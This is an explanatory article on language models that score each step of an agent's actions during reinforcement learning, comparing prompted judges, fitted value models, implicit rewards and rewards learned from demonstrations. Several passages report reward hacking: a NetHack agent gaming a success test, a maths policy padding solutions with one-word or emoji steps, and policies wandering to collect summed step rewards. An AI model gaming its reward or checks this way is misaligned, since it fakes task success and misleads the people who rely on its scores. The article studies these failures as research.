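# Language models as step-by-step reward models for training agents, and what happens when the reward model is wrong

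## Why a language model is asked to score an agent's steps

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to earn more reward. A language model working as an agent may browse the web, call software tools, operate a computer or steer a robot, and it takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has done the job. A second language model can give it feedback in the meantime by reading what it has done and scoring each step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists applications of such step scorers in mathematics, code, robotics and agents.

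Researchers use a language model to score an agent's steps because the agent can learn little from knowing only whether it succeeded or failed, and other sources of feedback are expensive.

### One task, thirty actions

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a text game set in simulated houses. The player reads a short description of a room, types a command such as "open cabinet 2", and reads what happened. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) uses the game to train small language models. One of its sample tasks is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet within 30 actions. A short solution takes seven: go to the shelf, take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to the cabinet, open it, and put the mug inside. But the agent does not know at the start where the mug is, so it usually has to search first.

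The *policy* is the model being trained. It picks the next action from what it has seen so far. A *step* is one turn of the agent, usually a little written reasoning followed by one command. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task, and the *trajectory* is the full record of its observations, actions and results in order. The *outcome reward* is a single number given at the end, for example 1 if a hot mug is in a cabinet and 0 if not. *Multi²* (2026) calls this feedback sparse because only completing the instruction counts as success.

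Suppose two rollouts fail. In one, the agent finds the mug at action 12, heats it at action 15, walks to the cabinet, and then keeps trying to put the mug inside without opening the door until it runs out of actions. The game responds to each failed command with "Nothing happens" and doesn't explain why. In the other, the agent walks back and forth between two shelves 30 times. Both rollouts score 0, although the first contains about fifteen sound steps and one misunderstanding. If each of 30 actions is either useful or not, there are 2³⁰ (just over a billion) possible patterns, and a score of 0 rules out little more than the one in which every action was useful. A score of 1 is not much more informative, because an agent that checked the same empty drawer ten times before finding the mug gets full credit for all ten visits. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called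 *credit assignment*.

Training on outcomes alone can still work, because useful actions appear more often in successful rollouts, but it takes many rollouts. Shridhar and colleagues' rule-based player splits a heat-and-place task into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and place the object. A beginner policy with a 50% chance of completing each subgoal succeeds about once in 64 attempts. The other 63 all receive the same reward of zero, including the one, on average, that failed only at the last subgoal. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) make the same point about hard mathematics problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Learning that another attempt failed provides little information, because most attempts contain an error somewhere.

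### What the alternatives cost

The traditional remedy is to write a denser reward by hand. For the mug task, a programmer might give the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the mug, but the policy can then collect that reward repeatedly by putting the mug down and picking it up again. If the programmer rewards heating, the policy may heat whatever is nearest. More generally, Choudhury writes that a manual reward has to capture every success and failure condition explicitly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. Some goals are hard to express as a formula at all, such as negotiating in a "versatile" style, an example from *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

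ALFWorld is an easy case for hand-written rewards. Shridhar and colleagues found it fairly straightforward to write a rule-based expert for the text game, where the simulator keeps an explicit list of facts, such as which object is in the microwave. They report that experts working directly in the physical simulation were prone to failure. A live website has no such list, so the objection to hand-written rewards is stronger for tasks outside simulators.

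Human demonstrations avoid the formula, but they take people's time. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used crowdworkers and annotation companies to record 22,625 computer tasks averaging 18.6 steps, or about 420,000 steps in all, and checked every task by hand. Other projects report the time each demonstration takes. For web tasks, *TimeWarp* (2026) reports just under two minutes per goal, with 1.3 retries per task, and expects a several-fold increase if annotators must also write out their plans and reasoning. For robots that a person steers remotely, *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, while *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 38 demonstrations per person-hour, partly because the work occupies two people. These three projects offer less labor-intensive substitutes for manual collection,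 so the researchers have some reason to emphasize the effort involved, yet even by their figures the time for a single demonstration seems manageable. But the total time grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and a new version of a website can mean collecting them again.

Demonstrations have a second problem, which more money does not obviously fix. A policy that learns by copying sees only the situations the expert got into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the policy errs with probability ε in situations from the demonstrations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than the Tε one might expect, because the first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covered. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the extreme case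 in which the policy never recovers. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and every step from t onwards is lost. With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the policy makes at least one error in 26% of attempts and loses an average of 4.2 steps per attempt, compared with 0.3 for a policy that recovers at once.

That is a worst case, and many households are more forgiving: an agent that opens the wrong drawer can try another. Experiments show a real gap all the same. Shridhar and colleagues trained two identical agents in the text game and tested them in the visual version of the same houses. One copied recorded demonstrations. The other used a method from Ross and colleagues, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. The second agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms against 6% for the copier, and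 10% against 5% in unfamiliar ones. The method needs an expert on call throughout training, which is cheap when the expert is a program and expensive when it is a person. Choudhury reports a similar difference with a newer language model. Copying 10,000 demonstrations gave 63.4% success, while a policy that practised in the game against a step scorer derived from the same demonstrations reached 86.6%. (The demonstrator was itself a language model, with a success rate of 91.0%.)

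The remaining option is to let the policy practise and have people mark its steps. In the best-known attempt, PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people label each line of machine-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Labellers first had to pass a 30-question screening test. The team collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions. Repeating this with variations was too expensive, so in follow-up experiments they used their largest reward model in place of human labellers. Agent records are no cheaper to label. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates a cost of roughly $9 per record for one dataset.

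Choudhury collects 10,000 rollouts in each round of reinforcement learning, and the policies take around 14 actions per game in testing. Three rounds therefore produce roughly 400,000 steps, about half the number labelled in PRM800K, for one household game and a small model. The first round's labels can't simply be reused, because the policy changes between rounds and takes different actions. A language model can score all of these steps for the cost of the computing time.

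### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Researchers first developed step feedback for language models in mathematics, where a step is a line of working and has no effect on the outside world. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first full comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone produced nearly the same share of wrong answers as training on human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). Among solutions with a correct final answer, however, 12.4% of those from the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a wrong step, against 3.8% for the best method with step feedback. Both figures are rough because of disagreement among the human raters.

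That work included a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step. The team trained it on 9,856 human step labels. As a rule of thumb, they recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. They also warned against generalising from mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, a bad step can help produce a highly rated result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

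Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems with far more labels. Their PRM chose the best of many candidate solutions for each problem and got 78.2% right on a held-out set of 500, well ahead of a reward model trained only on final answers. They attribute this to the step labels, which make credit assignment easier by showing where a solution went wrong. But they deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the PRM was tested only on a fixed pool and never on a policy that was learning from its scores. They caution that a system trained or searched with a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

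Kwon and colleagues dropped the labels. They gave GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, a description of the user's objective or a few examples of it, along with a text account of what the agent had done, and asked whether this satisfied the user. A "yes" became a reward of 1 and a "no" a reward of 0. This is a *prompted judge*, a general model that works from a written instruction with no training for the job. Agents trained this way, on simple games and a negotiation task, matched the user's objective 35% more accurately on average than agents trained on a baseline reward. The judge scored whole episodes, so it didn't help with credit assignment, but most of the games lasted only one turn anyway. In a bargaining game, the trained agents' accuracy rose and fell with the judge's. When the researchers gave the judge a single example and removed its explanation, the judge's accuracy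 fell by about 32% and the agents' by about 29%.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) came closer to scoring steps. It trained agents to play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game that prints short messages about events. A language model, Llama 2, compared pairs of these messages and picked the better one. The researchers trained a small reward model on its choices and used it to reward the agent during play. An agent trained on this reward alone finished with a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The researchers' explanation is that the model rewards messages like "The door opens", which tend to come before progress, so the learning algorithm has less credit assignment to do.

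In the same experiments, an agent trained on the language-model reward and the game's reward together learned to exploit the success test for one task, which was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The test recorded success about 30% of the time, but the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a particular monster, eat the corpse, hallucinate, and wait until some other creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as completing the task. The flaw was in the hand-written success test, not in the language model's judgments. However, agents trained on the game's reward alone never learned to do this, and a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down to look for the oracle.

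### Writing reward code and judging steps

Over the same period, other researchers had language models write the reward as a program. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a description of the task, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. They trained a separate policy with each candidate, then gave GPT-4 statistics from the best run and had it write 16 more. Each search took five rounds in total, or 80 training runs. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) cut the number of training runs to four. It had the model write a simpler function that estimates how far along the task is, and rewarded the agent for reaching levels of progress it had seldom visited. On 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, the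 resulting policies did slightly better than Eureka's. Using the progress estimate directly as the reward worked less well than rewarding seldom-visited levels.

Reward code and step judging both save human effort, but they fail in different ways. The language model finishes writing reward code before the policy starts training. A person can read the code, and it always gives the same reward for the same state. However, it can only use quantities that the environment exposes, such as the angle of a cup or the position of a fingertip. Eureka also needed a true measure of success to choose among candidate reward programs. A judge can work from text or screenshots, which are all that many websites and software tools offer. In the mug task, code would check whether the simulator lists the mug as hot, while a judge would read that the agent is carrying the mug towards the microwave and score that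 as a sensible move. The judge makes a new judgement at every step of every rollout, and nobody reviews these judgements in advance.

Steps in an agent task are also harder to judge than steps in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action in an agent task is not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes, and that a PRM, being a learned model, can be gamed. Opening a drawer that turns out to be empty may have been the best available move. If the judge marks it down, the policy learns to search less. If the judge favours steps with confident reasoning attached, the policy can learn to write confidently without completing the task. Using a language model as the judge saves developers the work of writing reward functions and collecting demonstrations and labels, but that saving is real only to the extent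 that the scores are right.

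## Four ways a language model produces a score for each step

The meaning of a score depends on how the language model produces it. A score of 0.7 for the command "go to microwave 1" is an assessment of the move if it comes from a judge working from a written instruction, but a forecast of how often attempts succeed after such a move if it comes from a model fitted to thousands of earlier attempts. The scores also go wrong for different reasons, because each method relies on its own assumptions, such as that the judge understands the task or that a demonstrator is competent.

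### A general model working from a written instruction

The phone maker vivo uses a prompted judge to train BlueLM-GUI, a model that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), the model is trained by reinforcement learning on hundreds of real phones with live accounts and current app versions.

The judge receives the user's goal, everything the policy wrote, every action it took and the screen at every step. The policy had less information, because it keeps all of its earlier text but only the last few screenshots. When the judge scores an action, it also has a record of what the action led to.

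For the attempt as a whole, the judge decides how many sub-goals the task requires (N_nec) and how many of them the policy reached (N_done). If the attempt took T steps, its score is

R = ½ × (N_done / N_nec) + ½ × (N_nec / T)

In the report, the first half is "progress" and the second half is "quality". If the mug task from the previous section has six sub-goals, a policy that reaches all six in twelve steps scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and one that reaches four in twelve steps scores about 0.58.

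As printed, the formula would reward a policy for quitting early. The quality term uses the number of sub-goals the task requires, not the number the policy reached, and it has no cap. A policy that gives up after two steps with nothing done gets a quality of 6/2 = 3 and a total of 1.5, more than the 1.0 for a perfect six-step attempt. The accompanying text describes quality as a measure of how many steps were needed, which suggests a share that could never exceed 1, so vivo may well use a safer formula than the one it printed.

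The judge also rates each action separately for credit assignment. A necessary action gets +1, a harmless but useless one gets 0, and one that pushes the task off course gets −1.

To make the score for the whole attempt steadier, vivo queries the judge several times and takes a majority vote. Voting reduces random errors. If a judge wrongly decides whether the policy reached a sub-goal 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five votes is wrong only about 6% of the time. But one model's mistakes on repeated queries are not very independent. If the judge can't tell a greyed-out button from an active one, it will probably misread the same screenshot in all five votes.

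In the same report, vivo uses three evaluators built in different ways to select recorded attempts for the policy to copy, because a single evaluator may hallucinate or have blind spots. One of the three reads system data from the phone. Vivo compares their results and sends unresolved cases to people. The report doesn't describe a similar cross-check for the reinforcement learning judge.

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider scale, from −3 to +3, in which the size of the score reflects the judge's confidence. After each attempt at a web task, the judge records what happened after each action, whether the action was useful, harmful or neutral, and how certain it is. A useful action gets +3 if the judge is certain, +2 if somewhat uncertain and +1 if very uncertain. Harmful actions get negative scores in the same way. Zero covers actions with no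 real effect, actions whose effect the agent immediately undid, and cases the judge cannot decide.

The size of the score is therefore a poor measure of how much an action mattered. Picking up the mug is easy to verify and gets +3. Deciding to search the kitchen before the bedroom may have saved fifteen steps, but a judge with low confidence in that gives it +1. Marking down doubtful judgements is sensible if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, but a judge that is confidently wrong still gives full marks. For text games, Li and colleagues use another prompt, which instructs the judge to match the size of its scores to the game's own points and to consider the full chain of consequences.

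They also use the scores without gradient updates, so the model's weights never change. A program adds each step's score to the discounted scores of the steps after it and stores the total in a memory, along with a short description of the situation and the action. When the agent later reaches a similar situation, the program looks up the stored totals and works out which candidate actions did better than average there. It then raises or lowers each action's logit, the raw number that a language model converts into a probability. On web tasks, each later step counts for a tenth of the one before, so a +3 followed by a −3 is stored as 2.7, and the stored totals stay close to the judge's score for each action alone. One advantage is that a developer could find and delete the record of a mistaken score.

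*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses only two labels, GOOD and BAD, which become +1 and −1. The judge reads the whole attempt and its final score in a single pass, and writes a short analysis before each label. If the final score is positive, a step is GOOD if it contributed and BAD if it was irrelevant, neutral or harmful. If the final score is zero or less, a step is GOOD only if it actively corrected or mitigated an error.

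That second rule is harsh on the failed attempt described earlier, in which the agent found and heated the mug but never opened the cabinet. The fifteen or so sound steps came before the mistake, so they corrected nothing, and a judge that followed the rule strictly would label them all BAD. Step scores would then lose much of what they were supposed to add. The rule's one advantage is that a judge following it cannot give a failed attempt high marks for steps that merely look competent.

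The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the judge's ability. For example, an agent looking for a mug might open an empty drawer. On vivo's scale, this step scores 0 if the judge considers it harmless but useless, or +1 if the judge considers the search necessary. On Li and colleagues' scale, it could score 0 for having no real effect or −3 for being clearly useless. Under Zhai and colleagues' rules, it scores −1 if the judge considers the drawer irrelevant, even if the attempt succeeds.

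All of these judges rely on a general model's existing assumptions about what makes a step useful. Nothing in the method ties their scores to how often a step leads to success, so a judge that is wrong about how a website works will repeat the same mistake throughout training.

### A value model fitted to rollouts

Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, scores steps by counting outcomes rather than asking for a model's opinion. It needs an environment where the agent can attempt tasks many times and a reliable outcome reward at the end. It estimates the *step value*, usually written Q, which is the expected final reward if the agent takes a given action now and then follows its current policy.

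The policy first attempts each training task several times. A program files every rollout under each combination of situation s and action a that it passed through, where the situation is the full history of observations and actions up to that point. For each combination, it averages what the rollouts went on to earn:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/n) × (sum of the later rewards, over the n rollouts that passed through s and a)

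In an invented example, suppose twelve rollouts share exactly the same history up to the moment the agent picks up the cold mug. Eight then go to the microwave, and six of those succeed. The other four go straight to the cabinet, and one of them succeeds after turning back to heat the mug. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimates are 6/8 = 0.75 for going to the microwave and 1/4 = 0.25 for going to the cabinet. Choudhury's formula can also discount delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a success four steps later counts as 0.81 instead of 1.

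The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Here the average is 7/12, or about 0.58, so going to the microwave has an advantage of about +0.17, and going to the cabinet has an advantage of about −0.33.

These averages become training targets for a language model that reads the situation and the action and outputs a number Q between 0 and 1. In Choudhury's experiments it is a model with 3 billion parameters, the same size as the policy. Training minimises the soft cross-entropy

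L = −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]

Soft cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy with a target that can be a fraction instead of only yes (1) or no (0). For a target of 0.75, the loss is 0.69 if the model outputs 0.5 and 0.65 if it outputs 0.9. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model outputs 0.75.

The policy then trains to choose actions with high Q, subject to a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving its behaviour away from that of a reference policy:

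maximise: average Q(s, a) − β × KL(new policy, previous policy)

The number β sets how strongly the update penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is the policy from the previous round, because that policy produced the rollouts on which the scores are based. A policy that moves far from it will reach situations that those rollouts never covered, where the model's scores are extrapolations. After the update, the new policy produces new rollouts and the procedure repeats.

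This construction handles exploration well. Opening a drawer that turns out to be empty gets a good score if attempts that search this way tend to succeed, even if the step looks wasted. The score also depends on the ability of the current policy. If the policy never learns to open the cabinet, heating the mug never leads to success, so that step gets a value of zero even though it is the right move. The zero is a correct forecast, but training on it can steer a weak policy away from the right move.

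The averages are rougher than the formula suggests. If the true success rate is 75%, eight rollouts give an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Most situations have fewer than eight rollouts, because a situation includes the whole history, and two rollouts stop sharing it as soon as one of them does something different. Choudhury notes that far fewer situations recur than appear once. For a step that only one rollout contains, the "average" is just that rollout's final result, so all fifteen sound steps in the failed mug attempt would get a target of 0. The model has to correct for this by learning from similar histories that ended differently. Much of the credit assignment therefore happens when the model is fitted, and depends on which histories it treats as alike.

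Choudhury also describes two variations. The first trains the model on pairs of actions from the same situation to predict which has the higher estimated value, rather than the value itself. This suits his method because he uses the scores to rank alternatives, but it discards every situation that occurred only once. The second adds information from an existing policy of moderate ability. The target becomes (1 − α) times the usual estimate plus α times the action's advantage under the existing policy, where α is between 0 and 1. That advantage comes from a larger stock of rollouts, so it makes the target more stable when new rollouts are scarce.

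In mathematics, researchers often get more data about a step by restarting from it. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, in which the policy runs 16 times from the point just after the step and the step is labeled 1 if any run succeeds. This label is lenient, since a step from which the policy has a 10% chance of success gets a 1 about 81% of the time. Restarting is difficult outside mathematics. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted file to try again. Choudhury avoids the problem by always starting from the beginning of a task, but this gives fewer rollouts for each step.

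Xi and colleagues' own method has the same name as Choudhury's, AgentPRM, but trains its model differently. They argue that a good step score should reflect two things: the chance of eventual success, which they call promise, and the change since the previous step, which they call progress. (This is unrelated to "progress" in vivo's formula.) If M_t is the model's score for step t and Q̂_t is its target, the loss for a step is

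½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² + β [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

Here β is a weight, set to 1 in the paper. Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.4 and 0.6. One model outputs 0.5 and 0.7, and another outputs 0.5 and 0.5. Every output is off by 0.1, so the promise term is the same for both models. The progress term is 0 for the first model, because its outputs rise by 0.2, the same as the targets, and 0.04 for the second, because its outputs don't rise at all.

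The progress term is a stand-in for the advantage. If an action always has the same result and the only reward comes at the end, the value of the situation before step t equals the value of the previous step, so subtracting the previous step's value from step t's value gives the advantage. But in the mug task the agent doesn't know where the mug is, so from its point of view the same action can have different results. Suppose opening cabinet 2 has a value of 0.4, and the mug happens to be inside. The obvious next action, "take mug", might then have a value of 0.8. Its progress term is 0.4, but its true advantage is close to zero because any sensible policy would take the mug. The increase came from the agent's luck in finding the mug at the previous step.

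Xi and colleagues also avoid restarting. They run 16 ordinary rollouts per task and build the target for each step partly from the final outcome and partly from the model's own scores for that step and later ones. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which a model learns from its own later predictions. A setting called λ controls the mixture, and they use 0.95. Without discounting, the target for a step ten steps before the end puts about 60% of its weight on the final outcome and 40% on the model's own scores. Labelling by restarts took 1.9 times as many tokens as this method on a shopping task and 2.8 times as many in a grid world. However, a model that overrates a type of step partly trains on its own inflated scores until final outcomes correct them.

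### A reward implied by preferences between whole attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, derive step scores without estimating a value for any step. Their method, iStar, only needs to know which of two attempts at the same task was better. Alongside the policy, it trains a second language model that also assigns probabilities to actions. The score for a step is

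r_t = β log [ P_PRM(action) / P_old(action) ]

P_PRM is the probability that the second model assigns to the action, given everything that came before, and P_old is the probability under a recent snapshot of the policy. β scales the result. The score is positive if P_PRM is higher than P_old and negative if it is lower.

Training uses pairs of attempts that the policy has just made, one better and one worse. Let S be the sum of the step scores in an attempt. The loss for a pair is

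L = −log σ(S_better − S_worse)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better attempt's total rises above the worse one's. This is an adaptation of direct preference optimisation, a common method for training chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues apply it to whole attempts, and compare against the latest snapshot of the policy instead of a frozen starting model.

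A model's probability for all the actions in an attempt is the product of its probabilities for each action. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score for the attempt splits exactly into one term per step. Training the total score to agree with the preferences therefore also produces a score for each step, without anyone having to label the steps.

Suppose two attempts are identical until the agent stands in front of the closed cabinet with a hot mug. In one attempt it opens the cabinet and succeeds, while in the other it tries to put the mug inside without opening the cabinet and fails. The shared steps have the same scores in both attempts, so they cancel in S_better − S_worse, and training can reduce the loss only by changing the scores of the steps where the attempts differ. If the policy gave "open cabinet" a probability of 0.2 and the second model now gives it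 0.4, the step's score with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log(0.4/0.2), or about +0.07. If the probability of putting the mug into the closed cabinet falls from 0.6 to 0.3, that step scores about −0.07.

Real pairs are rarely this simple, particularly when each step includes freely written reasoning. Two thirty-step attempts that differ from the start provide one comparison between two sums. If the successful agent also looked under the sofa first, that step can gain credit along with the useful ones. Only other pairs, in which agents looked under the sofa and failed, can correct this. Liu and colleagues' derivation shows that the loss is equivalent to learning some step-by-step reward that explains the preferences, but not that a limited number of pairs is enough to find the right one.

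The method also depends on ranking attempts, so a task on which every attempt fails yields no pairs. In a simulated online shop and a box-pushing puzzle, Liu and colleagues count an attempt as positive if its success score is above 0. In a simulation of social conversations, where no fixed rule can establish success, the attempt must score above 6 out of 10 for achieving the speaker's goal. GPT-4o, a general language model, assigns that score in evaluation. If a model also ranks attempts during training, the method still relies on a prompted judge, but one that judges whole attempts instead of steps.

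Earlier implicit reward methods scored individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Liu and colleagues score whole steps instead, arguing that token scores become too noisy over many turns.

Oh and colleagues qualify what such a score means. They study a policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has brought to its optimum, and compare its probabilities with those of the model it started from. The log ratio can stand in for the reward only if each action has a fixed result. That holds for a mathematics solution but not for an agent that receives web pages and replies from users. When results vary, the ratio instead equals the optimal advantage. For a step with no reward of its own, their equation reduces to

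β log ratio = expected value after the action − value before it

This resembles Xi and colleagues' progress measure, except that it averages over everything the environment might have returned, so a lucky find does not inflate the next action's score. The result does not transfer directly to iStar, because iStar's second model learns from preferences and is unlikely to reach an optimum. But it suggests that an implicit score is better understood as a comparison with the alternatives than as a standalone reward.

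Oh and colleagues use their result to score steps without training a reward model. They take a published model trained with reinforcement learning and the published model it started from, and compute the ratio. The ratio mostly reflects general differences in how the two models write if they are too different, and it carries hardly any signal if they are too similar.

### A reward learned from demonstrations

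Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, is for tasks with demonstrations but no outcome reward. It trains a language model to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. Each training example is a transition, which consists of a situation, the action taken and the situation that followed. Transitions from the demonstrations are labeled 1, and transitions from the policy's rollouts, including those from earlier rounds, are labeled 0.

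A plain classifier would only say how expert-like a single step looks. Choudhury wants a step value, which takes account of what comes later, so he uses the relationship between the two. The reward for one step equals the value of that step minus the discounted value of the next:

d = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the following situation, a′ is an action that the current policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. The classifier works on d, and the loss is

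L = −[average of log σ(d) over demonstrated transitions] − [average of log(1 − σ(d)) over the policy's transitions]

The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but Choudhury almost certainly intended the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would push d upwards for the policy's own transitions, which contradicts the paper's description of the method as binary classification.

In an invented example with γ = 1, a demonstrated step has a value of 2.0 and the next action has a value of 1.2, so d = 0.8 and the classifier gives a 69% probability that the step came from the demonstrator. If one of the policy's steps has a value of 0.5 and the next action has a value of 0.9, d = −0.4 and the probability is 40%. Training raises the first probability and lowers the second. Value can fall after a good step because Q counts the reward still to come, and an agent that has just collected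 some has less left to collect. Unlike the values in AgentPRM, these have no direct connection to the chance of success.

Once the model has learned Q, the policy trains on it with the same KL penalty as in AgentPRM. The policy then attempts the tasks again, its new transitions are added to the examples labelled 0, and the classifier is retrained. Unlike a policy that only copies the demonstrator, this one also gets scores in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

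The labels assume that the demonstrator's steps were good and the policy's were worse, which is not always true. When the policy picks up the mug exactly as the demonstrator would, its step still gets a 0. This mistake partly corrects itself, because identical transitions with opposite labels pull the classifier towards 50%. Equally good steps that the demonstrator never took don't get this correction. If the demonstrator always searched the shelves before the drawers, a policy that harmlessly starts with the drawers loses reward. Some of the demonstrator's steps may also have the wrong label. Choudhury's demonstrator failed about 9% of the test games, so unless someone removed its failures from the demonstrations, some pointless steps have a label of 1.

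The four constructions differ in what a developer has to supply and in what it costs to score a step:

| Method | Needs outcome labels? | Needs demonstrations? | Cost per step | Where its errors come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*; Li and colleagues; Zhai and colleagues) | Not in principle; Zhai and colleagues show the judge the final score | No | A large model reads the record and writes a verdict, again for every extra vote; no training | Misread screens or text, mistaken ideas about the task, ambiguous instructions; voting does not remove shared errors |
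| Value model (Choudhury's AgentPRM; Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM) | Yes, for every rollout | No | One pass through a trained model, plus many rollouts to train it | Few rollouts per situation, scores that go out of date as the policy changes, luck credited to the wrong step |
| Implicit reward (Liu and colleagues' iStar) | Yes, enough to rank attempts at the same task | No | One pass each through the reward model and the old policy, plus continual retraining | Wrong rankings, and useless steps that happen to occur in successful attempts |
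| Reward from demonstrations (Choudhury's InversePRM) | No | Yes | One pass through a trained model, plus demonstrations and rollouts to train it | The demonstrator's mistakes, and good steps that the demonstrator would not have taken |

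## How step scores change the policy

A training algorithm turns step scores into changes in probability. It gives each step a positive or negative number, then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with positive numbers become more likely and actions with negative numbers less likely. Ideally that number is the advantage. Algorithms usually estimate it from the *return*, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define as the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

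G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average return of other attempts, and what remains is the estimated advantage.

Summing suits some scores better than others. Vivo's scores of +1, 0 and −1 each rate a single action, so their sum at least rates the rest of the attempt. Choudhury's step values already account for later steps. Seven values of 0.8 would add up to 5.6 on a task that gives a single reward of 1, so his method never adds them.

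### Why a sum can reward wandering

Suppose an attempt at the mug task starts with the agent holding the cold mug. Five of the solution's seven steps remain, from going to the microwave to putting the mug in the cabinet. If a judge gives 0.2 for each useful step and the game gives 1 for success, completing them earns 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.0 without discounting.

In another attempt, the agent walks to the microwave and away again, over and over, until its 30 actions run out. The judge gives 0.2 for each approach and 0 for each departure, so the attempt's total is 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. No single score looks absurd, since taking a cold mug to the microwave is the right move, but training on these totals teaches the policy to walk back and forth.

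A larger success reward helps only partly. Wandering for T steps earns 0.1T, so the success reward must exceed 0.1T − 1 for a prompt finish to earn more, which is 2 for a 30-step limit and 9 for a 100-step limit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts agent attempts at 10 to over 100 turns. Even with a large enough reward, a policy that wanders for 25 steps and finishes in the last five earns more than one that finishes at once, however large the success reward is. Discounting is fragile too. With a factor of 0.95, finishing earns about 1.7 and wandering about 1.6, but if the judge's scores double, wandering again earns more, at 3.2 compared with 2.6 for finishing.

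The problem is older than language models. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, quotes a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Giving a bonus only once per milestone prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeating itself, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which attempts the policy favours.

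Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a language model learned the same trick in mathematics. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. With the final-answer reward alone, the model's accuracy on test problems rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. The policy had learned to pad its solutions with steps containing a single word or an emoji. In one example, the padding steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, while the opening steps scored 0.93 or more. The padding scores were low but still positive, so each extra step raised the solution's total, which reached about 146.

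### Paying only for changes in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Let Φ(s), the *potential*, be any estimate of how promising situation s is. When an action takes the agent from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

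[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last situations cancel. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy does. They therefore shift every policy's expected total by the same amount and don't change the ranking of policies. The factor γ makes the cancellation work with discounting too. Klassen gives the more general argument, in which the new value of an action in situation s is its old value minus Φ(s). Since this subtracts the same amount from every action available in s, it doesn't change which action is best.

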